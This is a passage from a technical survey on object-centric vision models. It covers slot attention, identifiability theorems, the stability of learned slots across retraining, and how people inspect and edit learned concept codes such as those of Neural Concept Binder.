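The reverse problem also arises, because members of some kinds change in ways that others don't. Xu and Carey give the example of a plant, which can grow much larger between sightings and still be the same plant, whereas a chair can't. Similarly, a hand changes shape in ways a toaster doesn't. Xu and Carey suggest that infants might first follow individual objects by position and path, then learn which properties change in which kinds of thing. A slot model that tracked objects reliably could in principle learn the same way.

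The number of clusters also affects how fine the categories are. With four clusters, each object in the example would be in its own category. People can categorize the same thing at several levels, as a teacup, a cup and a piece of crockery. Even *Neural Concept Binder*, which avoids some of the mixing of properties, gives only one level of detail for each block.

### What pretrained features bring in

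DINOSAUR and its successors start from a network, such as DINO, that has already learned something about kinds of object. DINO learns to give similar outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph. To do this, it has to rely less on exact colour and size and more on features that survive the changes, such as the texture of fur or the shape of an ear. Dogs in different photographs share many of these features, so their vectors tend to be similar even though no one has labelled them "dog".

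Slots made from these vectors should therefore be easier to cluster into kinds, but one slot is also more likely to cover several dogs. Comparing mBO for individual objects (instance-level) with mBO for whole classes (class-level) helps show this.

When a picture shows two dogs of equal size and each has its own accurate slot, the instance-level overlap is 1, but the class-level overlap is 0.5 because the best slot covers half of the combined dog area. If one slot covers both dogs, the instance-level overlap is 0.5 and the class-level overlap is 1.

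In the comparison of grouping methods on Pascal by Joy and colleagues, every method scored higher at the class level. The gap was 2.5 points for slot attention, 3.6 for the simplified version and about 5 for both ordinary and soft k-means. Such a gap can come from coarse masks as well as from grouping by kind, because a mask that covers most of a picture overlaps more with two dogs than with one. The version that collapsed and barely divided the pictures also had a gap of 3.8 points.

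DINOSAUR's transformer decoder gives a clearer sign of grouping by class. It raised the class-level score much more than the instance-level score, and coarser masks can't explain the difference because its masks were tighter.

Class-level mBO has a more basic limit as a test of categories, because it scores each picture separately. A model could get a perfect score by grouping all the dogs in each photograph into one slot, even if the dog slots from different photographs had nothing in common. To test whether a model has a category of dogs, a researcher would have to compare slots across pictures, for example by checking whether the slots most similar to a dog's slot also cover dogs.

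### Comparing networks with human judgements

Psychologists commonly measure which things people consider similar by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Given a red car, a red apple and a green pear, most people would probably choose the car. Researchers can give a network the same task by finding which two pictures have the most similar internal vectors and counting the third as the network's choice. If the car and the apple have the most similar vectors because both are red and shiny, the network's choice is the pear.

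Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. A perfect score isn't possible, because people disagree. In the best-known collection of these judgements, by Hebart and colleagues, people agree about two-thirds of the time.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) derived a short list of dimensions to explain people's choices and another to explain those of an image classifier. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or food. The network's included more visual properties, such as colour, shape and texture, and more that mixed the visual with the meaningful. Some of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, but a direct comparison with the human ones revealed substantial differences. An entry in a list of concepts can therefore look like a familiar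 category to an auditor who checks a few examples, but still group things differently from the way people do.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that networks have particular trouble with broad categories. Shown pictures of a dog, a fish and a chair, people can see that the two animals belong together even though they look very different. The researchers trained one model to imitate human choices, then used it to adjust several large pretrained networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people on both fine and broad categories, and did better on other image tasks. Part of the mismatch can therefore be fixed, but the fix relied on human judgements, so the result doesn't show that human-like categories would appear without them.

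Both studies compared vectors for whole pictures, which can include the background as well as the object, and neither tested a slot model. Someone could run the same task on slots by choosing the slot that covers the main object in each picture. If slots built on the adjusted networks agreed with people better than slots built on the original DINO, the difference would show how much a slot model's categories depend on its pretrained features. The test would also show whether separating an object from its background helps or loses information about what kind of object it is.

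### What a list of objects leaves out

Even perfect slots with perfect categories would cover only some of the things people notice at a café table. Gärdenfors (2020) argues in *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* that people divide the world into places and actions as well as objects, and that each of these three kinds of category stays the same under different changes. For example, a seat by the window is still the same place when someone else sits in it.

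The coffee in a cup is a substance, which Gärdenfors distinguishes from an object by its uniform material and lack of a constant shape or size. Pouring half the coffee into another cup leaves coffee in both, so the number of slots doesn't measure how much coffee there is. SlotPi applies slots to liquids, but its tests don't show whether any slot represents the concept "coffee".

If a model gives a whole cup one slot, parts such as the handle have no entry of their own. Giving the handle its own slot means something else has to record that it belongs to the cup. Kosiorek and colleagues' stacked capsule autoencoders (2019) address this by finding parts and then arranging them into objects, though the tests used small, simple images such as handwritten digits.

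A relation, such as a cup being on a saucer, belongs to neither object alone. Relations between objects affect PLATO's predictions, but the model has no entry that a person could read as "on".

A spill is an event with a beginning, an end and several objects. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* raises the possibility that people's ideas of an object and of a completed event both rest on a more general idea of an individual thing. If so, a model might be able to use the same kind of unit for both. Yi and colleagues (2020) built a system that answers questions about videos of colliding blocks and lists each collision separately, but people chose the event types in advance.

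A paper cup and a wine glass look quite different but share a function. Function can even outweigh location, as in Gärdenfors's example of the Australian parliament, which moved to a new building in 1988 and is still "the parliament". SpelkeNet's virtual pokes capture a small part of what people can do with a thing, but not what it is for.

Social roles are probably the hardest categories to learn from pictures of objects. A waiter and a customer may wear the same clothes, and they may swap roles tomorrow. They differ in who brings the plate, who eats from it and who pays, so a model would have to combine several people's actions over time to tell them apart. The 14-month-olds who remembered which cylinder had held up the base used a simple physical role to distinguish two similar things. Training a slot model only to reconstruct each object's appearance does little to make it record even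 a physical role like that.

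## Whether retraining gives the same inventory

Developers often retrain models, for example to add new pictures or fix a fault. Suppose an auditor has found that the fifth number in every slot encodes colour, and has written a rule that makes the model ignore that number. If the fifth number in the retrained model encodes a mixture of colour and size, the same rule will remove some of the information about both. The new model may still be accurate and its slots may still cover the right blocks, so the auditor may not notice that the rule has stopped working.

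### Two models that make the same pictures

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled pictures alone can't guarantee that a model separates properties the way people do. Their argument is easiest to follow with pictures of a single block that varies in size and shade. Suppose the two vary independently, each following a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Now define two new numbers:

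a = (size + shade) / √2

b = (shade − size) / √2

A large pale block, with a size of 1 and a shade of 1, has a = 1.41 and b = 0. A large dark block, with a size of 1 and a shade of −1, has a = 0 and b = −1.41. Changing only the shade changes both numbers, so neither measures size or shade alone.

On a graph, the new numbers are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees. The cloud of points for all possible blocks is round, so it looks the same after the rotation, and a and b are independent with the same bell curves as size and shade. One model could store size and shade, while another could store a and b and rotate them back before drawing the block. Both would produce any given picture equally often, so even infinitely many pictures would give no reason to prefer one model over the other, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

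The proof extends this to any independent properties that vary continuously. It converts each value to its percentile, converts the percentile to a point on a bell curve, rotates the results, and then reverses the two conversions. There are infinitely many rotations, so any good model has infinitely many scrambled versions.

The task may still be possible, because the theorem applies only when nothing restricts the model or the way pictures arise. An inductive bias, an assumption built into the model's design, can favour the right solution if it suits the data.

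Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the biases in six popular methods were enough. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of pictures, with 50 random starts for each combination of settings. These models had no slots and represented each picture as ten numbers. The method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated properties. The method and the strength of its main penalty together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest.

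The team also found no reliable way to distinguish good runs from bad without using labels. When the data and the score stayed the same, settings that had worked well before did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 80.7% of the time. On different data, they did so 59.3% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

### When a theorem can fix the objects

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) avoid the impossibility result by restricting how pictures are generated. They prove that slots are identifiable, meaning that any model meeting certain conditions must recover the true objects, up to stated ambiguities. Properties don't have to vary independently, so cups can appear mostly with saucers.

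Their theory treats a picture as the output of a function f, which turns the true description of each object into pixels. The function must meet two conditions. It must be compositional, which means that each pixel depends on at most one object. If Iₖ is the set of pixels that change when object k's description changes slightly, then no two of these sets overlap:

Iₖ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅ whenever k ≠ j

It must also be irreducible, which means that an object doesn't fall apart into independent pieces. Let r(S) be the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels S can change as the object's description changes. (Mathematically, it is the rank of a matrix of derivatives.) However someone divides an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, the following must hold:

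r(S₁ ∪ S₂) < r(S₁) + r(S₂)

A bottle with a printed logo can slide along a shelf, and the bottle and logo can each vary in colour. The pixels of each can change in two ways, with position and with colour. Together they can change in only three ways because the bottle and logo share a position. This is less than 2 + 2, so they count as one object. If the logo could slide separately, the total would be 4, and they would count as two.

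In this case the definition agrees with Spelke's. Brady and colleagues note the connection, and add that the shared information could be colour, which is closer to grouping by similarity. Two cups that moved separately but always matched in colour would also have a total of 3, so the definition would treat them as one object, although an infant who watched them move would see two.

The learned model must also be able to rebuild every picture exactly, each pixel it draws must depend on only one slot, and it must have no more numbers than the true description. The proof works by counting. Suppose a cup and a shoe each take three numbers to describe, and the model has two slots with three numbers each. The pixels that depend on one slot can change in at most three ways, so the total for both slots is at most six. If the model splits the cup between the slots, irreducibility means that the two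 parts, counted separately, change in at least four ways. The shoe adds at least three more, which makes seven and exceeds the limit. If the model instead puts the whole cup and the whole shoe in one slot, that slot needs six numbers but has only three. Each slot must therefore hold one object.

### Which number means colour

The theorem leaves two things open. The slots can come in any order, and each slot can encode its object's description in any smooth way that a decoder could reverse. If zₖ is the true description of object k, the slot that captures it contains

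ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

where hₖ can be any smooth, reversible function. Rotating size and shade is one example, so the problem that the theorem solves for objects remains inside each slot.

Suppose a scene contains a cube with colour 1 and size 3, and a sphere with colour 2 and size 1. The first model stores each object's colour, then its size. The retrained model stores colour plus size, then colour minus size.

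| | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Cube: (1, 3) | Sphere: (2, 1) |
| Retrained model | Sphere: (3, 1) | Cube: (4, −2) |

Both models separate the objects perfectly and satisfy the theorem. In the first, an auditor can change the cube's colour from 1 to 2 by adding 1 to its first number. The same edit in the retrained model gives (5, −2), which decodes to a colour of 1.5 and a size of 3.5. The colour changes by only half the intended amount, and the cube also gets bigger.

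The theorem even allows each slot to use a different encoding. Slot attention usually prevents this by giving all slots in a model a common format, but retraining may produce a different format.

*LinSlot* (2026) aims to discover the properties inside slots without using labels. It draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each property as a direction in its activation space. If some method could guarantee the same properties after every retraining, apart from their order and scale, an auditor would still have to find which number represented colour and recalibrate it, but wouldn't have to separate colour from size.

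### Letting objects interact

Later theorems relax the rule that each pixel depends on only one object. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow several objects to affect a pixel as long as their contributions add up:

f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ)

Each fₖ must also be nonlinear enough, because a linear function would let the slots mix, much as the rotation does. The training pictures must form a connected set, so that gradual changes can turn any scene into any other. Otherwise, slot 1 could describe the left ball in one group of pictures and the right ball in another.

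Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two moving balls, training each model from ten random starts. They scored how well each part of the learned description predicted one ball's position, with 100 as a perfect score. When the balls' positions were independent, additive decoders averaged 92.2 and unrestricted ones 53.9. When the positions were related, the averages were 99.9 and 78.1. All the models rebuilt the pictures almost perfectly, so reconstruction error would not have shown which ones had mixed up the balls.

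The same approach can't easily separate the properties of one object. Giving colour and size their own blocks of numbers would require their effects on the picture to be additive, but they aren't, because a cube's size determines which pixels its colour affects. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but limit the pictures the model can represent.

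*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Moving the front half of a car without the back half destroys the car, while a reflection of a cylinder in a shiny cube leaves both shapes intact. The paper measures complexity by how many numbers have to act together. With no interaction between objects, it recovers the result from the 2023 *Provably Learning* paper, and the next level gives the result for additive decoders. The new theorem covers one more level, where a pixel on the cube can depend on the cube's shininess multiplied by the cylinder's brightness. It doesn't cover cases where the pixel depends on those two multiplied by a third number, such as closeness. Brady and colleagues expect the proof to extend to such cases but haven't shown it.

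Their practical version is a transformer with two added penalties. One applies when a pixel depends on several slots, and the other when slots store more information than necessary. Both only approximate the theorem's conditions. The team scored how far each pixel depended on a single slot, where 100 means entirely. On CLEVR pictures, the penalties raised the transformer's average score over three runs from 54.8 to 83.8. Slot attention with its usual decoder scored 95.3, but partly because that decoder failed to reproduce reflections. Perfect separation is therefore not always the right goal, since a cube's appearance can depend on the cylinder beside it.

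Another approach makes assumptions about which descriptions are likely instead of how pictures form. Brady and colleagues count the 2024 work by Kori and colleagues on probabilistic slot attention as an example. They point out that such assumptions can be enough to separate objects in familiar pictures, but can't guarantee this separation for new combinations of objects.

### The conditions on a real table

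Few photographs meet the conditions exactly. The table below compares them with some common features of a laid table.

| Scene | Each pixel depends on one object | Contributions add up | Limited interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects, well apart | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A shadow or reflection on another object | Not covered | Only if its effect simply adds | Only if the interaction is simple enough |
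| A cup partly behind a jug | Not covered at the border | Not covered | Apparently not |
| Two identical cups | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Addition fails when one object hides another. If the jug has a brightness of 0.8 and the cup 0.5, a pixel where the jug hides the cup should be 0.8, but adding them gives 1.3. Lachapelle and colleagues removed pictures like this from their test with two-dimensional movement. The 2024 theorem adds simple products to the sum, but a few products can't describe how a pixel switches abruptly from the cup's colour to the jug's as the jug slides in front.

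Two identical cups cause a different problem, because swapping their descriptions leaves the picture unchanged, so the picture can't determine which description belongs in which slot. This may matter little for a still photograph, since either order would do, and Brady and colleagues expect that their proof could be adapted to this case. A ball completely hidden behind a box is a worse problem, because no pixel depends on it, so these theorems don't apply to a slot that is supposed to store its description.

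Real slot models also break the condition on slot size. Brady and colleagues trained slot attention and two other models on pictures of simple shapes with five properties each, but gave every slot 16 numbers. Models that rebuilt the pictures well and kept their slots separate tended to recover the true objects, as the theorem predicts. But the slots also held some information about other objects, which the decoder apparently ignored. An auditor could see a clean mask of a cube without realising that its slot also held information about a sphere. Another network using that slot might rely on the extra information.

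These failures don't prove that a retrained model will divide real scenes differently, because the conditions are sufficient but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Experiments are needed to find out whether slots are stable in practice.

### Ten runs of one model

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, trained the same slot attention model ten times on each of several sets of artificial pictures. They also tested a version that smooths the match scores between slots and patches, so that isolated specks have less influence. The table gives the average score out of 100 and the standard deviation over the ten runs. ARI is calculated like FG-ARI but includes the background.

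| Pictures | Model | Mean overlap | ARI | FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, up to six blocks | Slot attention | 49.5 ± 20.5 | 63.0 ± 42.1 | 97.1 ± 1.6 |
| CLEVR, up to six blocks | With smoothing | 64.1 ± 3.1 | 89.9 ± 2.2 | 95.3 ± 1.3 |
| PTR, objects with parts | Slot attention | 17.6 ± 14.7 | 19.6 ± 29.8 | 44.5 ± 18.8 |
| PTR, objects with parts | With smoothing | 43.8 ± 3.0 | 62.3 ± 19.4 | 60.4 ± 3.2 |
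| MOVi-C | Slot attention | 23.0 ± 9.8 | 25.9 ± 20.3 | 48.7 ± 7.0 |
| MOVi-C | With smoothing | 26.2 ± 6.1 | 33.2 ± 13.7 | 51.0 ± 3.7 |

An ARI of 63 with a standard deviation of 42 means some runs on the block pictures nearly succeeded and others nearly failed. In the bad runs, every slot included part of the plain background along with its block. FG-ARI barely changed because it ignores the background, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the model was very stable. On PTR, slots often settled into meaningless stripes.

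Smoothing helped a lot on the first two sets and less on MOVi-C, whose objects and backgrounds are more realistic. It made the results better and more repeatable. Smoothing uses no labels and assumes only that an object's patches lie close together, which is a small step towards Spelke's principle of cohesion.

The slots also start from random values, so one trained model can divide the same picture differently from one run to the next. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024), a survey, lists this as a known criticism of slot attention. A random start also doesn't guarantee that the slots will separate. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar after an update and are then hard to separate.

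In *Simplified Priors for Object-Centric Learning*, Patil, Radler and colleagues (2024) remove the random draw by computing the starting slots from the picture, and they need only one round of attention. Their model did about as well as earlier ones, or better, on simple artificial scenes. Computing the slots this way could make one trained model's output repeatable, but training still begins from random weights, and people still choose the number of slots.

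### Changing the number of slots

The number of slots is usually fixed for a whole set of pictures. Chatzisavvas and colleagues, for example, start with 7 slots for Pascal, 8 for COCO, 12 for MOVi-C and 25 for MOVi-E. Even iSEE, a recent video model that tracks hidden objects, has a fixed number for each dataset. A developer who retrains a model on busier scenes will probably give it more slots. A person in a picture who had one entry may then get separate entries for head, shirt and legs.

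Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, found that the mBO of DINOSAUR and SPOT on COCO changes considerably with the number of slots. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence by merging surplus slots or choosing a suitable number for each picture.

The merging method of Chatzisavvas and colleagues combines slots that compete for the same patches, averaging their contents in proportion to how much of the picture each slot covered. Merging during training raised DINOSAUR's mBO on Pascal and cut the standard deviation between runs from 1.9 to 0.17. That is encouraging for anyone who has to repeat an audit, though three runs are too few to measure variation well. On MOVi-C, the standard deviation with merging was still 1.3. Merging also can't help when a picture has more objects than the model has slots.

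QASA starts with more slots than most pictures need, up to 33 for COCO, and scores each one by how cleanly it holds its territory. Each patch goes to the slot with the largest share of it. A slot's quality is then

Q = (its shares of the patches it wins) / (its shares of all patches)

A slot with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three patches it wins, and 0.2 in each of two others, has a quality of 2.6 / 3.0, or 0.87. During training, QASA takes the highest-quality slots first, skips those that mostly repeat what it has already covered, and stops once the chosen slots cover 80% of the patches. The decoder works almost entirely from those slots. On new pictures, all the slots compete, and any slot that wins no patch drops out.

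Ouyang and colleagues report that QASA beat earlier adaptive methods, including Adaptive Slot Attention, by an average of 8.4% on mBO for individual objects. On real photographs, it also beat the best models with a fixed number of slots, which earlier adaptive methods had failed to do. People still have to set the maximum number of slots and several thresholds, but they no longer have to guess how many objects a typical picture contains.

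### Comparing the lists themselves

These experiments all compare scores across runs, not what the numbers in the slots mean. Two models can have identical masks and the same mBO but encode colour differently, as with the cube and sphere.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to train a model twice, show both versions the same pictures, pair the slots that cover the same objects, and try to predict the contents of one model's slots from the other's. If a flexible network could make these predictions but matching single numbers could not, the two models would have the same objects with different lists of properties. If single numbers did match, up to scale, the auditor's labels could carry over from one model to the other. Brady and colleagues already use a similar score to compare learned slots with the true descriptions of artificial objects.

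In the meantime, an auditor can keep a set of labelled pictures and use them to work out again what the numbers mean after each retraining. The impossibility result applies only when there are no labels, and even a few labels can rule out many of the scrambled versions. For example, two pictures of a block that differ only in shade are enough to show that a and b are not size and shade. The number of labels a real model needs is less clear. In the block-sorting tests by Tiwari and colleagues, labels on 5% of the training pictures were enough, but labels on 1% were not.

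## What people find when they inspect and correct learned concepts

A slot's numbers would be easier to interpret after each retraining if each property had its own part of the slot. *Neural Concept Binder*, the system that gives objects symbols such as A3, aims to separate properties this way. Its published tests include an inspection detailed enough for a reader to check.

### Splitting a slot into blocks

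The system builds on SysBinder, a version of slot attention from *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022). As in standard slot attention, slots compete for patches, and each slot receives a weighted average of them. SysBinder then splits that average into equal pieces, one for each block of the slot, and updates each block with its own small network.

Each block position also has a set of learned vectors, called prototypes. SysBinder replaces the block with a mixture of them:

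pₖ = exp(s · cₖ / √d) / Σₗ exp(s · cₗ / √d)

s ← Σₖ pₖ cₖ

Here s is the block, cₖ is a prototype and d is the block's length. A mixture of prototypes can hold only limited detail, which seems to make blocks specialise. When Singh and colleagues removed the prototypes, the slots still covered the right objects, but the blocks mixed properties much more. Nobody specifies which block should hold colour, and the model may use several.

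To measure the mixing, the team trained classifiers to predict each true property from the blocks, then checked how much each prediction relied on each block. If rₖ is property k's share of a block's total importance and there are K properties, the block's score is

D = 1 + Σₖ rₖ log_K rₖ

With four properties, a block scores 1 if it matters only for colour and 0.5 if it matters equally for colour and size. SysBinder scored nearly twice as high as earlier models on two of three sets of block pictures, though Singh and colleagues call its absolute performance "far from perfect".

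### From blocks to codes

*Neural Concept Binder* then clusters the blocks to turn them into symbolic codes. In a code such as C4, the letter identifies the block and the number identifies the cluster. The clustering method finds dense groups, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. If block A stores examples of A1 at (0, 0) and A2 at (1, 0), a new object at (0.8, 0.1) gets the nearer code, A2, and the model discards the exact values.

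This leaves at most 16 codes per object in place of 2,048 numbers. The team tested how much information survives by training decision trees to predict objects' properties from either the numbers or the codes. CLEVR-Easy contains only large metal objects, so the trees predicted only shape and colour. On CLEVR they also predicted size and material. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

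| Pictures | Labelled examples | From SysBinder's numbers | From the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| CLEVR-Easy | 20 | 64.9% | 94.2% |
| CLEVR | 2,000 | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| CLEVR | 20 | 79.1% | 88.6% |

The codes lose very little, and they work much better when labels are scarce, as they would be for most auditors. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of classifier, since a decision tree that can pick from 2,048 numbers and is trained on only 20 examples will easily fit a coincidental pattern.

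The list is also much longer than it needs to be. Most blocks had up to 20 codes on CLEVR-Easy and up to 50 on CLEVR, and a few had far more. With 16 blocks, an auditor could have several hundred codes to read, although fifteen property values are enough to describe these objects, excluding their positions. Codes are a poor fit for position because it varies continuously and has no natural clusters.

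### Reading and editing the codes

A person using *Neural Concept Binder* can view examples of a code, compare codes, swap them, and check which codes lie close together in the underlying numbers. If a red code lies next to a blue one while two purple codes are far apart, the block is badly organised and needs retraining.

On CLEVR-Easy, the examples for three codes in one block each showed a clear shape, but a fourth code had no obvious meaning. A colour block also had an unclear code, as well as two codes for purple. Swapping an object's code and redrawing the object can confirm what the code means, but this tests only the part of the model that draws pictures. A classifier that receives the same codes may use them differently.

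Merging the two purple codes just gives them the same symbol. Deleting a code removes its stored examples, and objects that would have matched it get the nearest remaining code instead. If a person deletes A2 in the earlier example, the object at (0.8, 0.1) becomes an A1, so anyone who deletes an unclear code should check which codes its objects get.

A person can also add a code by choosing examples for it. In one trained model, the team replaced the many position codes with a few examples of objects on the left and on the right. A classifier could then easily identify which half of the picture an object was in. Merging the existing position codes into "left" and "right" also worked.

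### Solving picture Sudokus

To test whether the codes are good enough to use, the team made Sudoku puzzles with pictures of blocks instead of digits. Every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A decision tree learns which codes go with each digit from one to ten examples of that digit, and an ordinary Sudoku program then solves the puzzle. Most of the tests used puzzles with 51 filled cells, all of which must be read correctly for the program to work.

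With ten examples per digit, the unlabelled codes solved about 50% of the puzzles, compared with 61% for slots trained on labelled objects. These figures match the averages over two sets of puzzles. On the easier set, which uses only shape and colour, the codes solved 63% and the slots 44%. On the harder set, which also uses size and material, the codes solved only 38%, compared with 78% for the slots. The test is severe because even a low error rate can affect many puzzles. The system misread only 1.35% of the pictures in the easier set, but if these mistakes were independent, half of the puzzles would contain at least one.

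The team then edited the codes in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 described each code's examples. The team deleted a code if its examples had nothing in common, and merged two codes if all their examples shared a property. In the second, the team deleted codes that a decision tree trained on the true labels hardly used. The paper calls this simulated human feedback.

| Puzzles | Examples per digit | Solved without edits | After GPT-4's edits | After simulated human edits |
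|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1 | 6.1% | 34.6% | 54.4% |
| Easier | 10 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 70.1% |
| Harder | 1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Harder | 3 | 12.4% | 16.2% | 36.2% |
| Harder | 10 | 38.2% | 27.8% | 49.0% |

GPT-4's edits helped when there were few examples and hurt on the harder puzzles when there were many. Its descriptions were inconsistent, so the team ended up removing codes that carried useful information. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well do better. The last column shows how much a list improves when the useless codes are removed using knowledge of the right answers, which a person looking at examples would not have.

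Results also varied between training runs. The published averages and standard deviations imply that, after the simulated edits, the three trained copies solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the harder puzzles with ten examples. The paper also gives results after discarding models whose codes were in the wrong positions relative to each other. On the harder puzzles, these results are consistent with discarding the copy that solved 2%, so inspection caught a real failure. On the easier puzzles, the copies solved about 97%, 69% and 44%, and the figures imply that the team discarded the 69% copy but kept the 44% one.

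### A published inspection, step by step

The most useful test for an auditor uses a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which a single object determines the class. A neural network classified the images using only the codes. The team estimated how much each code contributed to the decisions for a class, scaled these estimates within each block, and kept the codes that scored above 0.25. Someone then looked at examples of those codes and described the network's rule.

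| True rule | Codes kept | What the examples showed | Rule as read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | C4, H5, K5, O13, P6 | Grey; red or grey; large; grey; grey | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | B4, D4, H1, I1, K1 | Cube; small; small; small; small | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | B1, C7, H4, O1, P2 | Sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

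Four codes stand for grey, and one of them, H5, also covers red objects. Block H mixes properties, with codes that include "red or grey", "small" and "blue". The reader also has to interpret some codes by looking at others. O1 means "small or blue", and the reader took it as "blue", presumably because C7 and H4 both mean blue. That is a sensible guess, but an auditor who didn't already know that the spheres were large could easily have written "a small blue sphere".

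Each of the three readings is missing a condition: the cube's shape, the metal or the sphere's large size. The list of codes isn't clearly the cause, since it had a code for cubes (B4) and one for large things (K5). No code in the table means metal, but the codes as a whole must carry that information, because accuracy on CLEVR averaged 97.3% across four properties. Even if the other three were perfect, accuracy on material was at least 89%.

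The paper's appendix doesn't show whether the network ignored the missing conditions or the explanation left them out. The cut-off of 0.25 could hide a code with a small but real influence. The network classified more than 95% of new pictures correctly, but it could have done this without learning the full rules. Among the three deciding objects, only one is large and grey, only one is a small cube and only one is a blue sphere, so the shortened rules separate the classes perfectly if nothing else is in the picture.

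An auditor needs to know whether the network ignores shape or the explanation merely dropped the shape code. In the first case, the network will probably put a large grey sphere in the first class. In the second, the auditor will report a fault that doesn't exist. Someone could test this by taking the codes for a large grey cube, changing the shape codes to those of a sphere, and checking whether the network becomes less confident. The paper doesn't report such a test.

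### Switching off grey

The team also trained the network on pictures with the grey-cube shortcut. One trained model scored 99.2% on new pictures with grey cubes and 79.3% when the colours varied. Penalising the network for relying on the grey codes reduced this gap, and setting those codes to zero and retraining reduced it further.

This is a success for codes learned without labels, but it depends on finding every code for grey. Switching off H5 also removes information about red objects, while leaving it on preserves a partial signal for grey. If a person switches off all the grey codes, grey objects become the only ones with no colour code, and a network could in principle learn to recognise them by that absence. Removing the colour codes from every object would prevent this, but it would also hurt accuracy on any class that depends on colour.

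Even correcting every class rule can't repair errors made earlier in the model. Stammer and colleagues supplied the true rule for every class in CLEVR-Hans3, but their labelled version still made mistakes. When they also gave the classifier the true properties of each block, it became nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from getting the blocks' properties wrong. Supplying the true rules also raised accuracy from 91.0% to 95.0% on CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes, four of them with misleading training pictures, and some rules that depend on position. A program simulated the user's feedback in these tests as well.

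### Information that the labels don't mention

Small differences in the value of a continuous entry can leak information that its label doesn't cover. A code can't vary in this way, but duplicate codes can also leak information.

Suppose a person has labelled two equally common codes "purple", and 90% of the objects with one code are metal, compared with 10% of the objects with the other. A classifier can then guess a purple object's material correctly 90% of the time from codes that supposedly describe only colour. Knowing which of the two codes an object has provides about 0.53 bits of information about its material, out of a possible 1.

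An auditor can test whether a classifier uses differences that the labels don't mention by swapping one of two codes labeled "purple" for the other and keeping everything else the same. If the classifier's decision changes, it may be using such a difference, although an unfamiliar combination of codes could also change the decision. Changing the object itself helps to separate these explanations. If replacing a purple metal cube with a purple rubber one changes the "purple" code, that code depends on material.

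An auditor can check the whole list at once by replacing every object's codes with those of another object that has identical labels. If accuracy falls, the classifier probably relied on information the labels leave out, a problem called leakage. *Neural Concept Binder* mentions leakage as a weakness of continuous representations but doesn't test its own codes for it. Merging duplicate codes should reduce leakage, so shortening the list this way may also make its labels more accurate.

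### Choosing the names first

Some later systems avoid having to interpret codes by fixing the concepts in advance. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses slot attention to find the objects, then uses labels on as little as 1% of the data to steer the model towards chosen concepts such as shape and colour. The system from Tiwari and colleagues, which did well on CLEVR-Hans3 with labels on 5% of the pictures, also changes how many numbers represent each property during training, moving eight at a time from properties it has learned well to those it has learned less well.

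On CLEVR-Hans3, 5% comes to about 450 labelled pictures, which seems a reasonable amount of labelling if it saves people from guessing the concepts' names. Tiwari and colleagues also penalise correlation between the numbers for different properties. This should reduce leakage but can't rule it out, because a number and its square can be uncorrelated even though the first determines the second.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* uses existing models to find objects and describe them in words. Either Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on labelled photographs, or Segment Anything picks out candidate objects. SpLiCE then uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to describe each cropped object with a few words from a large vocabulary. Only the final layer, which outputs the answer, needs training.

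The crops helped most on COCOLogic, a set of photographs whose classes depend on combinations and numbers of objects. Accuracy was 58.8% with words for the whole image only, and 60.0% when the whole image could have as many active words as the version with crops. Adding crops raised accuracy to 68.8% with Mask R-CNN and 62.4% with Segment Anything. Mask R-CNN had an advantage because it was trained on COCO, the collection COCOLogic comes from.

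For one photograph, the words for the whole image included "pelican", and the crops showed that there were two. A person can read such a list without studying examples of each entry, but a familiar word may not mean what the reader expects. The paper warns that small crops often produce unreliable words. It also cites Debole and colleagues, who found that concepts from such pretrained models can match experts' labels poorly even when the final answers are accurate. Keeping the crops' lists separate made them easier to read but generally scored lower than combining them by sum or maximum.

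### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) read a model's rule and also checked their reading against the model's behaviour. Their agents learn old Atari games by trial and error. Each agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour, and calculates relations such as distance and speed using formulas that the team wrote. A small network learns which action to take, and the team converts this network into a decision tree that a person can follow.

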